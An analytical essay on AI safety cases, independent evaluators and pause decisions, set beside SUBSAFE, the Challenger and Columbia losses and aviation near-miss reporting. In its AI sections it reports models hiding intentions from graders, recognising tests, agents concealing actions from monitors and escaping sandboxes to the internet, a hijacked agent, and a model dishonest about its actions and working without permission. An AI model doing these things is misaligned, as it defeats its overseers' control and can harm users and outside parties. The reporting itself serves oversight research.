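An AI safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Much of the alignment work is removing chances for the model to earn rewards by cheating. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, agents should find and repair faulty training tasks, and people should also review the data. The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further progress. Automated graders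 should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions.

To test containment, OpenAI wants developers to use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own sandboxes and every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. It also wants them to keep the agents' records in a form that nobody can alter, and to have the run pause automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert from the monitors within a set time.

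Once a team has written its case, someone else looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. Nobody had this job on the Nimrod. The team has to respond to the report before the case goes to senior leaders, any of whom can refuse it. The company must be ready to pause every affected run at once if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. After a serious incident, it should publish what it learned.

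The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slowed its releases. None of these cases appears to be public, and OpenAI does not seem to have set a maximum probability of serious harm that each case must show the system does not exceed.

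OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. That description is fair, but it also means that each new model weakens the evidence from the last one, as the new catalyst did at the chemical plant.

The AI safety blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, judged that doing everything on the list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he did not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to record a misalignment incident whenever a model attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up.

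His first objection points to a problem with the form of the guidelines, which are mostly a list of tasks. A team could review its data, attack its sandbox and write its dissent report without ever stating what this work is supposed to prove.

### Four claims that depend on one another

The outside assessments that OpenAI has arranged to complement its safety cases are closer to the classical form. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will examine:

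- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Each of these claims could be false, so a critic can dispute specific points. But the four claims aren't independent reasons for confidence. If assessors find no subversion in tests or internal use, there may have been none, or they may have missed it. The second and third claims therefore depend heavily on the fourth. If a future model could plan an attack without leaving readable traces, three of the four claims would weaken together, just as a common cause can disable several safeguards in a machine at once.

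A dissent report also depends on people who feel free to write one. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote to the company's safety bodies. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and the other two had worked on a 2024 proposal for safety cases about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but an author who fears for their job has a reason to leave the most damaging doubt out of a dissent report.

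### The weakest step in a published case

The best-known public document of this kind about a real model is probably Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, from October 2025, which mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, released earlier that year. Its main claim was that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, but not completely negligible. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, that it was not good enough at hiding complicated plans, and that monitoring and other safeguards made successful sabotage even less likely. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion, but not with every part of its argument.

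The weakest step is inferring the model's goals from its behaviour. Anthropic measured how the model acted in tests and in use, and concluded that it probably had no hidden aim. A model with a hidden aim might have produced much the same results if it recognised the tests, so good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence by the ratio that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. For Opus 4, Anthropic could also rely on the model's limited abilities. That support becomes less reliable with each stronger model, so the safety case has to depend more on the evidence about goals.

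### What assurance specialists object to

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend assurance cases for AI, but in 2024 they worried about how developers were approaching them. They thought developers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly, said too little about which risks were tolerable, and lacked theories from which anyone could derive a model's behaviour. The lack of theory is the most serious problem. Engineers at the chemical plant can argue from a simulation to a real demand because they understand how gas flows through a vent. Nobody has an equally good reason to expect a language model's behaviour in a test to carry over to a new situation.

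Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without using enough of the method. The record of safety cases in other industries, which supporters cite, is relevant only if AI developers use them in a similar way. In much of the AI literature, researchers take a finished model and explain why it seems safe to release. In aerospace, an engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument.

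They also criticise a published template for showing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The template therefore doesn't explain why a model that fails the tested tasks could not succeed at others.

Feakins and colleagues' own example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this into two dangers, deceptive models and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and give evidence from development, deployment and later use. The example illustrates the form clearly, but addressing two dangers is hardly enough to support so broad a claim. They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo in which extra training reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept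 the rest as residual risk. Those rates come from tests, and 1% is a hundred times the failure rate allowed for the shutdown system. Few of the remaining cases would be catastrophic, but a developer would need to justify an estimate of how many.

They also have difficulty with the worst outcomes. If AI could end human civilisation, they note, even a negligible probability would seem to give an infinite risk. They suggest resolving this with the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. It is hard to see how that helps, because no precaution's cost could be grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. Society would still have to decide what probability it will tolerate.

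AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control untrustworthy models, argues that safety cases encourage bad habits of thought and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This narrows the disagreement but does not remove it, because the company collecting the evidence still wants to conclude that its system is safe enough.

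AI researchers can fairly reply to the assurance specialists that their own early papers were sketches, and that established methods need a fixed purpose and failure data that nobody has for these models. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, since a team now has to make its case during training instead of waiting until release. But some of the decisions Feakins and colleagues have in mind come even earlier, such as whether to leave information about biological weapons out of the first training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

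## Independent checks and the power to stop work

A reviewer at the chemical plant may be right that a new catalyst makes the test results worthless, but that alone won't delay the start-up. If she works for the plant manager and he has promised to start production on Monday, she may keep quiet, or he may overrule her. Safety-critical industries therefore try to make reviewers independent of the people whose work they review, and give some reviewers the power to stop that work.

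### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence.

Reviewers are technically independent if they took no part in the development and work out the problem for themselves. This protects against shared blind spots. A programmer who entered a pressure limit in the wrong unit will probably overlook the mistake again when checking the code.

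Managerial independence means the reviewers report to someone outside the project, choose what to examine, and can share their findings without the project's approval. This protects them from deadline pressure and from managers who want to steer them away from parts of the work.

Reviewers are financially independent when someone outside the project controls their budget. The project then can't cut their funding after an unwelcome finding, and the reviewers have less reason to soften a report to win another contract.

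Reviewers are often only partly independent. The Boeing employees who reviewed parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf knew the aircraft well, but Boeing paid their salaries. A government inspector isn't paid by the manufacturer but may know too little about the aircraft to find a mistake. Even a fully independent reviewer may only be able to give advice, so it also matters who can refuse permission to proceed.

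### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England with 129 people on board. It had just spent about nine months in a shipyard. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed and let in seawater, which short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew tried to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air, but tests on a similar submarine later showed that moisture in the air could freeze and block the flow. Some specialists think an electrical failure came first.

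The shipyard had tested 145 of Thresher's roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14% of those tested below standard. If the sample was representative, about 400 substandard joints remained when the submarine sailed.

Within two months the Navy set up a submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding. Other programmes cover the reactor, the weapons and most fire protection.

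A new submarine cannot begin sea trials until the Navy has certified it. Certification requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts about a part that rest on observations, measurements or tests somebody else can verify. The Navy accepts an X-ray of a weld as evidence, but not the welder's reputation. If the record for a valve is missing, the Navy treats the valve as uncertified, even if it is sound. The rule still applies after the submarine enters service. Anyone who opens a certified system has to record what they removed, what they replaced and how they tested it, and the submarine needs that record before it can dive normally again.

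The Navy divides authority among three groups. A programme manager runs each class of submarine and is responsible for its cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the requirements and decides which exceptions are acceptable. A safety and quality office checks that everyone complies. The programme manager can choose among the options the technical authority accepts, but cannot approve one it has rejected, even if the submarine is a year late.

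Auditors from the safety office compare a submarine's records with its hardware before it goes to sea. They also regularly visit shipyards and contractors to examine how they work. Headquarters undergoes audits too, and its managers must resolve the findings like everyone else. The Navy made the safety office independent only in 1985, when it worried that discipline had slipped, and the office's audits soon found discrepancies in certified work.

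Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has lost one at sea since then, USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification and sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board.

This comparison makes the programme look somewhat better than it should. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War, and SUBSAFE's rules on flooding would not obviously have prevented two of those, a battery explosion in 1949 and a collision in 1958. Submarines and their crews' training also improved for other reasons. An accident in January 2005 is more direct evidence. USS San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed, which killed one sailor and tore open the forward ballast tanks, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface.

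SUBSAFE also depends on honest records. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, admitted that she had falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. The fraud lasted from 1985 until 2017, when a colleague noticed altered test cards. An auditor who reads a test record without repeating the test is unlikely to discover this kind of fraud.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The joints between the booster's segments were sealed with rubber O-rings, which stiffened in the cold. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers had found serious signs of leakage after it. They wanted to wait until it was at least that warm, but the forecast for the night was well below freezing.

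NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol asked for a break in the conference call. Thiokol's general manager, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to withdraw the objection without the support of the engineers who had raised it. The next day a seal in the right-hand booster failed and seven astronauts died.

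The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know the engineers had objected. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to the call. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the safety staff reported to the managers whose work they were meant to check.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he and his colleagues had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. They couldn't do so that night, partly because they had not compared the damaged flights with all the others. The commission did this later. All four flights launched at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was:

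7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300. Under a rule like SUBSAFE's, the lack of evidence that the seals worked in such cold would have been enough to stop the launch, without this calculation.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision for years, argued that the managers broke no rules and sincerely thought the launch was safe. If she is right, the case for a separate technical authority is stronger, because more honest managers would not have helped. NASA did not learn this lesson, and after it lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigators recommended an independent technical authority and cited SUBSAFE as an example.

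### Why nuclear companies accept one another's inspectors

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends around two weeks watching people work and comparing what it sees with the industry's best practice. INPO then grades the plant and reports its findings to the company's chief executive.

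INPO has no legal power to shut down a reactor, but companies have strong reasons to listen to it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that an accident at one plant could ruin the business of all the others, so every company had an interest in the others' safety. Chief executives learn the grades INPO gives one another's plants at an annual meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant if its operator ignores problems there.

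Pressure from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, can work slowly. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator shut it down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's chairman and president left. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly but prevents the public from checking its judgements.

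Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a similar joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Like the utilities, they could all suffer from an accident at one company. But American utilities mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers into the control room. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer could learn methods that would be very valuable to a rival. There would also be no regulator with the power to shut down a company that ignored the new body.

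### Safety boards and government institutes

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a safety committee led by its own chief executive, Sam Altman, and three other directors, as reported in OODA Loop's *OpenAI begins training next AI model as it battles safety concerns* (2024). Altman left the committee later that year. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can stop the release of a model under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025.

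That gives the committee real power and some managerial independence, but it can use that power only on decisions that reach it. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. By contrast, a SUBSAFE programme manager must seek certification.

Anthropic's arrangement was closer to ordinary management. Under its 2025 scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough, then informed the board and a trust that appoints some of the board's members.

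The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, also test models. They are financially independent of the developers and technically strong. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made these vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. But both institutes work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, which don't let them forbid a release.

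### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

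Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

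Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also evaluating Anthropic, and Accenture has a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

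METR has since investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. It is valuable that an outsider could publish this finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. METR also cannot make Anthropic act on the conclusion.

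Before the pledge, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research each send one researcher to examine its monitoring system, between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and if it did, the evaluators were not free to say so. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

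The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also brief. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators:

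- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to. Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will choose its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
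- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of the September pledge. The four teams bring a good deal of technical independence. Their managerial independence is much weaker, because OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment in advance and controls much of the access. OpenAI has some legitimate reasons for this, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or private data. But METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a company can protect its secrets and still allow broader access and more freedom to publish.

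Evaluators also need the developer's employees to be willing to talk to them. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

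### What the law can require

The leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It encourages each company to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no penalty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the Accord.

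Illinois and California have passed laws on audits of frontier developers. California's earlier disclosure law, SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside evaluators and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Requiring a company to accept an audit makes it harder for the company to avoid scrutiny, but does not by itself give the auditor the power to stop work.

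States can also sue AI developers. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may change how a company behaves, but only after something has gone wrong.

The European Union has stronger powers over models on its market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But because these powers are tied to the European market, they would be of little use against a model that attacked someone while its developer was still testing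 it in the United States, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would close this gap, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of a new model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. All frontier companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators, under a system modelled on banking supervision.

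The other two elements would limit the pace of development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't suggest values for these thresholds.

This proposal would bring AI much closer to the nuclear industry, where an official outside the company can refuse permission. It would also leave states free to impose stricter rules, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

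thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of it but doubts that the assessments and audits would have enough force. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it actually follows. Others think the proposal too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. A ban would avoid arguments about whether a safety report was good enough, but somebody would still have to decide which models were too powerful.

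### When AI companies have stopped

Without such a law, companies have decided for themselves whether to stop. In each of the five cases below, the developer made that decision and also judged when, or whether, it could go ahead.

| Decision in 2026 | Reason given | Before or after harm? | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Safeguards had to keep up with capabilities | After the Hugging Face attack | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment |
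| August: Anthropic pauses its higher-risk training environments | Alignment and security needed work | After its models had breached outside organisations | Anthropic's own decision, after several weeks |
| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A model had reached the internet | After an escape | Attacks on its own defences, followed by repairs |
| September: OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests | Before release | No release; OpenAI plans more training from the same base model |
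| November: Anthropic delays its next model | Security and alignment needed improvement | Before any known incident | Anthropic will decide in January 2027 |

OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models it meant to deploy. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August, while it tried smaller ones. Altman said OpenAI had always intended to act if capabilities outpaced safety work, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't specify a measurement at which training must stop.

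One part of the pause resembled SUBSAFE more closely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that many other tasks had to wait until OpenAI moved them to environments that met its new security standards. Those tasks could not resume merely because two weeks had passed.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that an agent that reached a public chatbot during training caused users' images to leak. OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

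The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This is better evidence than a calendar date, but there may still be routes that are difficult to exploit, and a more capable model may find those easier. OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to confirm that the repairs were good enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports a further safeguard that OpenAI described in November. If the monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, its work stops automatically, without a manager's approval.

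OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a check working before release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Comparing it with an earlier model gave OpenAI a more definite reason to stop than a general sense that safety was falling behind. But a model can do better than its predecessor in such a comparison and still be too dangerous. Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. The cancellation therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a popular and profitable model that had a rare but catastrophic fault.

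Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next generation. The shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require is more than four times as long.

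Acting before an accident is an improvement on the pauses that followed one. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Amodei calls these voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's scaling policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

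Anthropic had changed a commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth AI safety level, including the warning signs for it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having defined those warning signs in detail. Anthropic answered that a newer version of its safety policy had replaced the promise, and that the policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

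A serious argument for dropping the pause pledge is that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, a less careful one may build the dangerous model first, and the careful company will have less influence over what happens next. OpenAI made a similar complaint about its September pause, saying that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage without any assurance that other laboratories had comparable standards.

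A pledge to pause matters most when the developer has a lot to lose by pausing, as it would in a close race, so the exception for competition removes much of the pledge's value. The delay in November shows that Anthropic will still slow down when it isn't obliged to, but not that it would stop for as long as the evidence required, because Anthropic chose both the length of the delay and the standard for ending it.

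Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how he would find this out. The managers who approved the Challenger launch would presumably also have stopped it if they had believed it was unsafe.

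## Learning from near misses

The easiest way to discover that a system is less safe than its makers believe is to study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Across fifty chemical plants with the two-channel shutdown system, both channels would fail together when a shutdown was needed only about once in 4,000 years. But if staff test each channel every month, their 1,200 tests a year should find one or two failed channels. If they find ten, the vents stick more often than the fault tree assumed, and engineers can correct the design before anyone dies.

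### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but it had no way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

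The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in April 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports. By December 2023, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter to clarify details. They then remove everything that could identify the person and destroy the original report. AOPA, an association of American pilots, says about 7% of reports reach the public database. If a report describes a continuing danger, the analysts alert whoever can fix it. They had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports.

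The resulting changes are often small. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge the X painted on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway, so pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. NASA can't order such corrections, so it depends on the cooperation of those who can make them.

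Pilots have a strong reason to report. If they send a report within ten days of breaking a rule, or of when they learned or should have learned that they had broken it, the FAA may still find a violation but waives the fine or suspension. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had no such finding in the previous five years. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

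Voluntary reports don't show how often something happens. The system received about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but the danger of flying did not grow at the same rate. People report what they notice and think is worth reporting, so the reports are better for finding hazards than for counting them.

### Measuring how close an event came

Nuclear power had a case similar to TWA's. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor asked it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had still not done so when the same sequence led to the accident at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.

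American nuclear operators must report such events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by telephone within one to eight hours, depending on the type of event, and usually in writing within 60 days. Since 1979 the NRC has also analysed events to see whether they were precursors to core damage.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures. If an event challenged the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts mark whatever failed that day as failed in a model of the plant, then calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged. If staff found equipment broken when it wasn't needed, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC counts such a fault as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million. Its 2024 cases include an oil leak from a failed gasket on an emergency generator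 at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State.

The same reasoning works for the chemical plant. Suppose the pressure rises, the vent in channel A sticks, and channel B saves the vessel. Nobody is hurt, but the analysts want the chance that B would have failed too. If 5% of failures have a shared cause and each channel otherwise fails on about 1 demand in 1,000:

P(B fails, given that A has failed) ≈ 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051

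The plant therefore came within about a 1 in 20 chance of an explosion. If the engineers can show that the cause could not have affected B, such as a dent in that one valve, the figure falls to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there was no demand, but a test shows that A had been dead for three months. With a demand every ten years, the chance of an explosion in that time was:

0.25 years × 0.1 per year × 0.051 ≈ 0.0013

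That is more than a hundred times the risk the company had agreed to tolerate in a whole year. Without the calculation, a manager might have recorded only that a valve needed replacing.

Precursor analysis can begin only when somebody treats an event as abnormal. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC later estimated that this had raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 1,000, which is exceptionally high. Rust from the corrosion had been clogging air filters for years, at times so badly that staff changed them every other day, but they had treated the clogging as a maintenance problem.

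### Columbia and the normalisation of deviance

NASA's Space Shuttle managers made a similar mistake with foam. The Shuttle's external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam, and under the original requirements, no debris from the tank should hit the orbiter, whose heat shield was fragile. Foam came off anyway, starting with the first flight in 1981. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the damage after each landing, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem rather than a threat to the crew.

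In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off a space shuttle's fuel tank, near the struts that held the orbiter to the tank, and dented one of the boosters. Managers did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before flying again. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same place struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Investigators later fired a piece of foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

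Foam had come off that part of the tank on at least six earlier flights without disaster, which made it seem harmless, and the managers treated these lucky results as a safety margin. By the rule for failure-free tests, six such flights show with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster each time was below about 39% (1 − 0.05^(1/6)).

Diane Vaughan had called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch. A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, they analysed the damage, decided how much was acceptable, and later accepted more. Each decision had an engineering argument behind it and passed an official review. The Columbia board concluded that NASA had repeated the pattern.

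The anomaly that matters is easier to pick out after an accident than before it. The Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had granted waivers for over 3,000 of them, so managers could not ground the fleet for every departure from the requirements. But an organisation that only asks whether the last event caused harm will relax its standards whenever it is lucky. Managers could have guarded against this by deciding in advance how large a piece of foam would stop the flights, and by asking after each strike what the same piece would have done to the weakest part of the wing.

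### Are such accidents inevitable?

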